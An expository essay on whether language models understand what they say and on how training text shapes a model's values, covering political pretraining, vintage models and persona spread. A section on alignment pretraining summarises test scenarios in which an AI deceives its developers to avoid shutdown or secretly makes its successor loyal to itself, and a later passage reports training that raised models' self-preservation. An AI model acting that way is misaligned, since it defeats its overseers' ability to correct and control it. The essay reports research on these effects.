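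Inferentialists, including the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, hold that a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning. Knowing the word "bachelor", for example, requires being able to infer that a bachelor is an unmarried man. Text records an enormous number of inferences. On this view, a model that learns to make them correctly has learned what the words mean, even if it has no experience of the things they refer to. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a version of this view for language models in 2022.

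The view fits some words better than others. Mitchell and Krakauer describe critics who think the meaning of "tickle" includes the feeling. A model can infer that tickling makes people laugh and squirm, but it has never felt a tickle. Prime numbers, by contrast, can't be touched, and most of what there is to understand about them lies in their relations to other numbers, which text can state in full. Even Bender and Koller accept that people's intents can concern abstract worlds.

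Inferentialists treat correct inference across many uses of a word as evidence of understanding. By that standard, the potemkin experiments are evidence against understanding in the models tested, which could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it, and so had learned only part of the role of "rhyme".

Another reply to the grounding problem is that a model's words refer to things in the world through the people who wrote its training text, even if the model knows little about those things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had got it from speakers who could tell the trees apart. A model also gets the word from people who have seen elms. The comparison isn't exact, since Putnam had seen plenty of trees and intended to use the word as other people did. Whether a model can intend anything is part of the dispute.

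Some defenders say that text preserves enough of the world's structure for a model to recover it, as the colour study suggests on a small scale. But structure alone can't determine what the words are about. A list of Othello moves fits a mirror image of the board as well as the board itself, so a model couldn't work out from the moves which one the players used. Something besides structure has to connect the words to what they are about, and the history of the text is a good candidate, because the players who produced the moves were looking at one particular board.

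Beckmann and Queloz discuss a third way to make the connection. Some philosophers hold that an internal state represents a thing if its function is to do so, and that it gets this function through a history of selection, as a heart gets the function of pumping blood. Training also selects a model's internal states for what they contribute. On this view, if training has kept a pattern because it helps with text about elms, the pattern has the function of representing elms, and using it for a beech is an error. A critic can object that training selected the pattern for predicting the word "elm", which is a different function from representing the tree.

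### Accounts based on abilities

Functional accounts define understanding by what a system can do, which avoids the question of reference. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework in which an examiner chooses the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations that matter for a subject. Whether a system understands the subject depends on how well it meets that standard. The same model could therefore count as understanding tides by a school's standard but not by a harbour authority's.

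Descartes thought that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. A machine might produce a few fitting phrases, but he didn't believe that any fixed mechanism could respond to everything, so he took breadth as the evidence of thought. Language models now respond sensibly to almost anything, so people who still deny that the models understand need a different sign of thought, or have to show that the breadth is deceptive.

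Competent performance is sometimes deceptive. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which an early language model, BERT, came close to human performance. Other researchers found that words such as "not" tended to appear more often in one of the two possible answers than in the other. When they removed this clue, BERT did no better than chance. A larger model can exploit more clues of this kind, including some that people would never notice. So evidence for a functional account has to come from tests in which such shortcuts don't work, and a model that passes one test may fail a differently designed one.

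Lin takes a cautious position in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), separating competence at tasks from agency, and functional understanding from human understanding. A model may explain contracts reliably without having beliefs, wishes or a body. These distinctions make it possible to describe what a model can do without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

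Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in a model's internal mechanisms and distinguish three kinds, which require different evidence.

Conceptual understanding requires a single internal pattern that connects many descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found such a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. To test whether the model used the pattern, the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

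A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as where a bridge is, and can track changes, as Othello-GPT does with its internal board. The evidence is that researchers can read these facts from the model's activity and change its answers by altering how the facts are represented there.

Principled understanding requires a rule that covers many facts. A clear example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours do at 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to answer almost all new sums correctly.

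The researchers worked out how. The network treats each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full circle, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this on several circles at once. If k is the number of times a circle turns for every 113 steps, the score for each possible answer c to the sum a + b is

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

with one term for each value of k. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle. A single circle isn't precise enough, as this example for 55 + 71 with two circles shows:

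| Possible answer | Circle with k = 1 | Circle with k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 30, but together they single out 13. The real network used five circles.

Beckmann and Queloz think this meets the main philosophical conditions for understanding a principle, because one true rule unifies many facts and extends to new ones. Searle would disagree, since he uses an adding machine as his example of a thing that understands nothing. But engineers build the rule into an adding machine, while the network found its rule from examples. Whether that difference matters depends on whether understanding means having a rule or being able to find one. In either case, the network can't explain its rule or use it for anything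 except these sums.

Large models rarely rely on a single rule, and instead use what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combines a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of its last digits. In other experiments, researchers found a mechanism that correctly detected whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Other mechanisms sometimes overrode it when the premises sounded absurd, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding their shortcuts. A correct answer is therefore not enough to show whether a model reached it by understanding, and they conclude that models deserve less trust than people who give the same answers.

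Wei offers a way to define degrees. Let t : φ mean that t explains φ. In Wei's earlier logic, a person i understands why φ is true if there are two explanations, t₁ and t₂, such that i knows

t₂ : (t₁ : φ).

t₁ explains φ, and t₂ explains why t₁ does so. If φ is the fact that most coasts have two high tides a day, t₁ might be the moon's gravity, and t₂ the difference between its pull on the near and far sides of the Earth. Someone who knows only t₁ has minimal understanding. Wei's newer system adds higher levels for scientists and an ideal level that nobody reaches. The number of levels of "why" a model can answer would then be evidence of how well it understands, though it might have memorised the answers to common questions.

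None of these kinds or degrees includes knowing what a tickle feels like. Experiential understanding requires having had the experience, while functional understanding only takes the ability to reason and act appropriately. Harnad treats the question of experience as separate even from grounding. A robot could connect the word "tickle" to a touch on its side and respond in every way as a person would, and behavioural tests still couldn't settle whether it felt anything. Many subjects don't depend much on experiential understanding, though. A geologist who has never felt an earthquake can understand earthquakes better than most people who have.

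Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models may have a new kind of understanding. They associate the human kind with compact causal ideas learned from little data, and the new kind with statistical patterns too large for people to grasp. If such patterns let a system predict and act as well as concepts do, they ask whether the patterns should still be called shortcuts. But a pattern that fits only the tides on record may give no guidance when conditions change, as on a planet with two moons.

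### Lookup tables and compression

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block raised a problem for functional accounts by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If the table covered every possible conversation, the machine would pass any test of its answers. Most people agree that it would understand nothing, because it never works anything out. If that is right, an account based only on the answers is incomplete, because how a system produces them also matters. It also follows that breadth alone can't amount to understanding, since no system could have broader knowledge than this one.

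Such a table couldn't exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model can't even store its training text. If it holds about 2 bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with smaller models suggest, Llama 3.1 405B can hold about 810 billion bits. It trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, so it can hold about a twentieth of a bit per token. Recording a choice between two equally likely tokens takes one bit.

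A model has to compress what it reads. An efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits to record a token to which the model gave probability p, so lowering the prediction loss is the same as shortening the code. For example, recording "moon" takes about 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.001, and one bit if the probability was 0.5.

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is a kind of compression. In Wei's summary, a person who understands something has a compact representation of it from which they can recover the information that matters. Nanda's network is a good example. The full table for its arithmetic has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the network replaced them with one procedure. On this account, the evidence for understanding is a short internal description that generates many correct answers, including new ones.

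A model can memorise a small corpus, but as the corpus grows, memorising it all becomes impossible and finding shared structure saves more space. In a broad corpus, that structure can span several subjects. Physics, navigation and marine biology all involve the tides, so one good representation of tides can help the model predict text in all three.

The argument shows that a model must find some structure, but not which structure. Training favours whatever compresses the text, which need not be what explains the world. Yildirim and Paul point out that there are many ways to compress the same data. A zip program does this by finding repeated strings of characters, without understanding anything about the file. In the orbit experiment, a model that could have used forces mostly used ellipses, which also summarise the data compactly.

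Arbitrary facts, such as the founding years of institutions, are hard to compress, and learning more of them doesn't improve a model's understanding of anything. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that models partly separate such facts from more general abilities. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. Much of a model's breadth may therefore contribute little to its reasoning.

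Even where a rule exists, training may not push a model hard enough to learn it. Nanda's networks learned theirs only when training also penalised large parameters, which discouraged memorising. Compression can also go too far. The statement that a forest fire started from lightning, arson or a campfire is compact and covers many fires, but it doesn't explain any one of them, so such combined explanations get a lower grade in Wei's logic.

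### Images, tools and action

Many current models train on pictures and sound, and developers let them run programs, search the web and control robots. In 1980 Searle considered a robot with a camera and limbs and wasn't persuaded that it would understand. He imagined that some of the Chinese characters entering his room came from the camera and that some of those he passed out moved the robot's legs. He would know none of this and would still be matching shapes. Today's systems closely resemble his description, because they convert images into tokens before processing them, as Keller and Eisenmann explain. Anyone who accepted his original argument therefore has no reason to change their mind.

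Training on images is a stronger answer to Harnad. The numbers that encode a photograph of a horse depend on how the horse looks, whereas the letters of "horse" are arbitrary. A model that learns which pictures go with the word has something like Harnad's first layer, and can build on it with descriptions. The pattern that responds to both pictures and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge is evidence that this happens. Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained only on form, so it doesn't apply to a model also trained on images.

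An experiment on beliefs shows the kind of gap that images might fill. Tomer Ullman told GPT-3.5 about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that a person who saw only the label would expect chocolate, but often predicted the same when the bag was transparent. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which many such errors disappeared when the researchers stated that a person can see through the bag. The models could reason about beliefs but hadn't connected "transparent" with seeing what is inside. That suggests the models lacked visual experience, though a single sentence of text often made up for it.

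It isn't clear how much people depend on their senses when they understand a sentence. Some experiments found that reading about an action activates brain areas for perception and movement. But Casto and colleagues note that some of these effects depend strongly on the task, and others have failed to replicate. They still think that deep understanding needs brain systems beyond those for language. The language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog, so another part of the brain must detect that the first makes no sense.

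Tools let a language model act and see what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. This largely answers the Java example, because a coding agent can run a program, read the error and correct its mistake. It therefore has access to what the code does as well as to its form. However, the agent keeps what it learned only if the surrounding software saves it or developers later train the model on the results.

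The answer therefore varies from word to word. An agent that deletes files works with files directly. It may also read tide gauges and compare the readings with its predictions, which connects "high tide" to measurements of real water, but no current tool gives it the experience of being tickled.

### What a correct proof shows

Proofs should be good evidence about understanding because mathematics avoids most of the grounding problem, but a person can now submit a correct proof that a model found and be unable to say why it works. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the program committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

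A computer can check a formal proof by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This is the sort of work Searle imagined doing in his room, and few people would say the checking program understands the theorem. A correct proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not that whoever or whatever wrote the proof understood it.

Finding a proof is harder without understanding. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, so blind search is hopeless. Claude tried about 650 failed ideas before it found its result on the zeros of the zeta function. To succeed after so few attempts, it must have been good at judging which ideas were promising. It can't have looked up the answer, because nobody had published one. On a functional account, this is strong evidence that Claude understands at least the part of mathematics involved.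 Searle would accept these facts but deny that they show understanding.

For people who want more evidence of understanding than a correct result, other abilities would be more informative. A mathematician who understands a proof can usually identify the assumption it depends on, predict where the argument would fail without it, and adapt the method to a related problem. If understanding involves compression, shortening a proof can also be a sign of it. For example, Claude helped shorten the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though some of the reduction may have come from deleting redundant steps.

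The STOC conference now requires a video in which an author explains the work. This is a sensible test for people, who seldom explain a difficult proof well without understanding it, although an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. The same test would reveal less about a model, because it was trained on many explanations. An examiner would learn more by changing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the model what happens to the proof.

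## How changing the training text changes a model's outlook

When two language models disagree about whether to dam an estuary, the cause may be the text they learned from, or it may be a difference in size, design or post-training. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers train copies of one model on different text and ask every copy the same questions.

### Partisan news and forums

An early experiment of this kind tested whether political text could bias a model even when it isn't openly hateful. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text. They used six collections of similar size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

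The researchers measured the models' views with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, one of which is that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit for its shareholders. The answers produce an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Higher economic scores are more right-wing, and higher social scores are more conservative. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences, so the researchers gave it "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply, and another model judged whether the reply expressed agreement.

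The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text. Most shifts were small, but RoBERTa's social score had the largest reported change, from 2.97 to −3.03, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Training on Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and training on news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score (0.90 against 0.61). Feng and colleagues suggest this is because people on forums argue more about social issues while newspapers report more on the economy. Longer training on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the ends of the scale.

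The training also affected which false claims the models caught. When the researchers fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect political misinformation, the left-leaning ones were stricter with claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more false claims from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning versions did the reverse. Overall accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original model's, so an average score would have hidden most of the difference.

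Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the political compass test has vague statements, an unclear scoring method and a focus on Western debates. They also note that BERT and its relatives gave more socially conservative answers than GPT models, and suggest that this is because older books made up more of BERT's training text. The comparison can't establish that this difference in data weighting is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways.

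### What a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, controlled the training text from the start to test whether text about dangerous AI makes a model more likely to behave dangerously. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users would reject, for example by deceiving them to avoid being switched off.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals that its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety.

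The researchers generated documents about AIs in situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. For each of these questions, the AI chose well in about 2,800 documents and badly in about as many. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They included imitation research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, so they could use these to test whether any effect went beyond the situations in the training text.

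They then trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. They left the first model's corpus unchanged. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. For the other two, they added either the good or the bad examples to the unchanged corpus, and these examples made up about 1% of the tokens. All four models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

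| Training text | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column covers the questions with matching documents, asked with a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. Without that prompt, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 35%, 31%, 27% and 13% of the time, in the same order.

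The likely mechanism is that a base model asked what an AI would do predicts the answer from what it has read about AIs. In the same way, a model that had read that the fictional chatbot Pangolin speaks German answered in German when imitating Pangolin. Tice and colleagues call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, or self-fulfilling alignment when the examples are of good behavior.

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the model trained on the unchanged corpus, which picked it 45% of the time, had only a weak overall preference. The bad examples barely changed that preference. The good examples gave the model a strong preference for the aligned action, even on questions that had no matching documents. Removing the discussion of AI helped less. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in dangerous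 situations, while many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

The position of the text in training mattered as much as its quantity. In another experiment, the researchers kept the original pretraining and midtraining, then added a final billion tokens. Half of these were examples, which made up less than 0.1% of the model's training data. Good examples reduced misaligned choices to 0.9%, and bad ones raised them to 73.5%, well above chance. After post-training, late good examples did about as well as good examples spread throughout training, with 9% misaligned choices under the same prompt. Developers already put selective text into midtraining to improve mathematics and code, and this result suggests the same text could have an outsized effect on a model's outlook.

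The oddest result came from the model given bad examples throughout pretraining. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 21% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the unchanged corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. But models given bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end did worse than the unchanged-corpus model, at 42% to 43%. The first model's rate of misaligned choices had also fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples hadn't changed, and the researchers found no error that would explain the drop. They trained only one model on each corpus, so the results may be partly due to chance.

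Choosing between two labelled options is much easier than behaving well during a long task where nobody points out which actions are at issue. The models were too small for tests with tools or many steps. Even the held-out questions covered the same kinds of danger as the documents, and the same model wrote both sets of questions. The effect also seems fairly narrow, because the good examples hardly changed the base models' scores on the five standard personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness.

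The researchers also rewrote public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a loyal AI companion, but these stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. They suggest this is because most of the stories' text is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a river journey to the design of a successor.

Good examples may also be unnecessary if post-training is good enough. Olmo 2 7B, a model of similar size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same prompt. The comparison is rough because the rest of its pretraining and its post-training were also different. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can change what a model does in situations like those in the text, but not that developers need to add such text to get good behaviour.

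Later training can also weaken such values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that learned compassion for animals in midtraining. Further training for helpfulness weakened that compassion more than training on code did, in every language tested.

### From narrow text to a general view

In these experiments, the added text was about the views the researchers measured, but text can also change views on subjects it never mentions. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models took on a nineteenth-century manner when they answered questions about other subjects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites this as a case of harmless training text shifting the identity a model adopts.

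One explanation is that a base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and old bird names are a clue to which kind is writing. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the writers a model can imitate is a nineteenth-century naturalist, and that a naturalist is ten times as likely as anyone else to use each old name. If each name counts as separate evidence, then after n names

odds of a naturalist = (1/999) × 10ⁿ.

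The odds are about even after three names, and about 100 to 1 in the naturalist's favour after five. Fine-tuning doesn't do this calculation, but it rewards any change that makes the old names more likely. Making the whole model write more like a naturalist is one such change, and it may be easier to learn than a separate exception for every bird.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Aaron Beck's theory that a person's reactions to everyday events come from a few core beliefs about themselves. For example, someone who believes they are incapable might miss a bus and think that they can never plan anything properly. The researchers had GPT-4o write reactions based on each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. They then trained ten models, with between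 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions per belief. These reactions almost never named the belief.

They measured the result with a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians. Each situation had six replies, one for each belief, and the model's choice was the reply it gave the highest average probability per token. The main analysis used only kinds of questions that the training text hadn't covered, such as how a person copes with an event or explains why it happened. Before training, the models chose each belief a sixth of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, an increase of 14 to 24 percentage points.

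A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful answers doesn't explain this. When a model chose a reply of the same tone as its training text, the reply expressed the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third if only tone mattered. The exception was models trained on the belief of being unlovable, which moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable". Clinicians also confused these two beliefs most often when they sorted the replies.

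The training also affected behaviour. Models trained to react as if they were incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions, although the training text contained no such questions. On questions that both they and the models trained on the opposite belief could answer correctly, they chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the other models.

Presenting the same reactions as someone else's thoughts weakened the effect but did not remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the text attributed them to a person called Sam, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. If this holds for pretraining, a history book that quotes a bigot could make a model somewhat more bigoted, though the surrounding text would probably counteract this by contradicting the quotation.

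The models may not have learned a belief in any strong sense. People who believe they are incapable react mainly to events that test their competence, but the models' shift was largely the same whatever the situation. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of what the models learned may therefore be a preference for certain kinds of sentence. Wu and colleagues define a belief by its pattern of responses, and the result still holds under that definition. These beliefs are also about the self, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how text shapes views of society.

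Nobody can yet reliably predict how far such effects will spread. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other traits. On average, the side effects were about a quarter as large as the intended change. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on 50 examples of a trait, the best predictor of the side effects was the side effects of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, based on descriptions of the traits, had a rank correlation of only about 0.35.

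When Hunter and colleagues used reinforcement learning to strengthen the same traits, the side effects were quite different, with a correlation of 0.42. The method of training shouldn't matter much if training simply selected a character for the model to imitate, so imitating a kind of writer is probably only part of the explanation.

It also seems hard to teach a model a behaviour in one subject without the behaviour spreading to others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, for any two subjects, the behaviour a model learned in the first predicted how much carried over to the second, and that this relationship was similar across model families and sizes. Changing the usual training settings reduced the spread only by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers could avoid this trade-off in some cases.

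### Models trained only on old text

Training a vintage model involves a much larger change to the corpus, since every document comes from a different society. If text forms a model's outlook, a vintage model should have views that few people hold today. There is little published evidence on whether it does.

In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that they trained on text up to cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They write that such models reproduce a period's beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements more reliably than modern models do, but they give no sample answers or measurements there. They expect this advantage because a modern model can't discard what it learned about later events. A historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 knows that a world war followed, and any model trained on accounts of that war retains the same information,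 even when a prompt tells it to ignore it.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers tested the model's knowledge and language skills but not its attitudes. The closest they came to testing attitudes was asking it to define nine words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution. It mixed older and newer meanings from the period its training text covers, describing a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses and a train as cars drawn by a locomotive.

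Luo and colleagues also found that TypewriterLM knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, so a filter based on first publication date had let in volumes from almost two centuries later. They warn that modern social values could leak in the same way and would be harder to notice than a wrong date, since a surprisingly liberal answer about marriage might come from a leaked document or from a reformer writing in 1890.

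Post-training can also introduce modern values. To limit this, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned TypewriterLM only on answers in which almost all the words appeared in a passage from before 1913. This should keep out most modern vocabulary, although modern models still helped select the answers.

A model trained on Classical Chinese shows more clearly how a corpus limits the ideas a model can use. According to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), the model explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials setting manufacturing quotas. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, it said yes, then discussed the Confucian duty of children to their parents. Its explanations were wrong, though grammatically flawless. These answers show which concepts the model uses for unfamiliar things, but they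 are weak evidence of what it would approve or condemn.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to predict whether a model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Half the experiment used talkie, the vintage model trained on text from before 1931, and the other half used GPT-5.5. People tend to think society was more moral in the past, but participants who had dealt with talkie became less inclined to think so than those who had dealt with GPT-5.5. This suggests that talkie's moral judgements differed from what people expected of the past. However, the two models also differ greatly in size and ability, and the researchers note that such an experiment can't establish what people believed in 1930.

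Even a model with no leaks would represent only people who got into print. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that many of the characters one vintage model produced were physicians, journalists and gentlemen, and that a surprising number lived in London. Göttlich and colleagues cite a related warning that some records are more likely than others to survive and be digitized, so a model trained on them may reproduce colonial hierarchies. A vintage model may therefore misrepresent what the poor thought, even if it accurately reflects what educated Londoners published about them.

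### Modern models playing a period role

Training a model on old text can reproduce period style better than telling a modern model to answer as someone from 1913, though prompting is far cheaper. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared the two approaches. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. A third model, which they had trained to date prose, placed most of GPT-1914's writing in the early twentieth century and most of GPT-4o's in the twenty-first. Adding 20 examples of period prose to GPT-4o's prompt didn't help.

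Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, on about 2,000 period passages was enough to fool the dating model. To see if it would also fool people, the researchers chose topics that people understood differently at the time. These included beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus, and descriptions of distant countries, which tended to slide into generalisations about race. Experts saw four answers to each question and tried to identify the one from a real period source. This table shows how often they picked each kind:

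| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on period text | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 4% |

If the answers had been indistinguishable, experts would have chosen each about a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But the experts weren't perfect judges, and they found it hard to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be to seem plausible for 1914.

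Newer models imitate the style much better. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 writes a passage meant to be from 1884, a judge usually dates it to within four years of 1884. But GPT-6 exaggerates whatever sets the past apart from modern norms. Characters in its novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody at the time would have, and the women can be absurdly pious. Its outlook is like that of a person today who has read about the Victorians and is imitating them. A vintage model has no modern norms to contrast with the past, so it should be less prone to this exaggeration. It may still lack a consistent position in time, because its corpus mixes authors who lived generations apart.

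### Economics, law, medicine, philosophy and religion

Developers could learn how giving more weight to one discipline affects a model's values by pretraining the same model several times, raising the share of a different subject each time (economics, law, medicine, philosophy or religious writing), and comparing the results. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Luo and colleagues, whose historical corpus includes court proceedings, parliamentary debates and scientific papers, note that they didn't study how the proportions affected their model.

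An experiment by Graham and colleagues using economics questions comes closest to a direct test. They wrote 200 questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers were in dry academic prose and contained nothing that a moderation filter would reject. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked it about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most of these subjects, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its views on neutral matters, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, and its score on school mathematics problems barely changed.

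Putting five of the training examples in the prompt shifted the original model's answers in the same direction, but by less. So GPT-4.1 already associated the economic views with views on other subjects, and fine-tuning strengthened the association. One would expect this of a model trained on text by many people who hold both.

The balanced answers also moved the model to the right. This could mean that economics carries assumptions favourable to markets even when writers try to be fair. It could equally mean that GPT-4.1 began on the left, as language models typically do, and that balanced text drew it towards the centre. Training on balanced answers about another discipline would help distinguish these explanations, because only the second predicts a similar shift.

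Other results suggest that economics itself was not the main cause. Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly tone reduced the shift, though the content was the same. Training on musical taste could also have a stronger effect than training on economics. When the researchers asked open questions about social groups, 51% of the answers were extreme after training on the preferences of a conservative country-music fan, compared with 28% after the right-leaning economics and none before training. Although a taste for country music doesn't imply any view about other people's rights, it is a strong clue to the kind of person who is speaking.

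Some of the extreme answers may also reflect a loss of caution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of the model trained on right-leaning economics rose from 0.09 to 0.28 in a test for extreme right-wing content. Its score in a test for extreme left-wing content rose about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31, whereas a purely ideological shift should have raised only the right-wing score.

The nearest evidence for medicine concerns food safety. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine, with frequent references to purity and contamination. The model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions then fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on answers with false health claims lowered it to 0.10. The voice of a medical text may therefore matter as well as its accuracy, and a corpus with a large share of health advertising could affect a model even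 if every claim in it were true.

Hunter and colleagues included two ethical theories among their 24 traits. Training on deontological answers, which judged actions by rules and duties, made three models more inclined to preserve themselves. Training on virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, made them more spiteful. Both shifts were a little over half a standard deviation on the researchers' scale. It is hard to see why virtue ethics would lead to spite, and the researchers ran each combination of trait, model and method only once, so the finding needs repeating. The training text was only 50 short answers per trait, so we can't infer from this what a model would learn from Aristotle or Kant.

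Literature is the only discipline whose text researchers compared with an artificial substitute. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral dilemmas from classic fiction. The model became more decisive, but its moral judgements did not improve. A version trained on invented dilemmas picked up most of the same style of argument, so the style came mainly from what the training rewarded. The only reliable effect of the literature was slightly more direct answers.

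There is no direct evidence on how legal or religious texts change a model's outlook. The closest substitute for law is Graham and colleagues' experiment, in which training on answers about workplace policy also shifted GPT-4.1's political views. The Classical Chinese model was trained on a corpus full of Buddhist and Confucian ideas, but that corpus differed from a modern one in language, period and subject matter, so nobody can isolate the effect of the religious texts.

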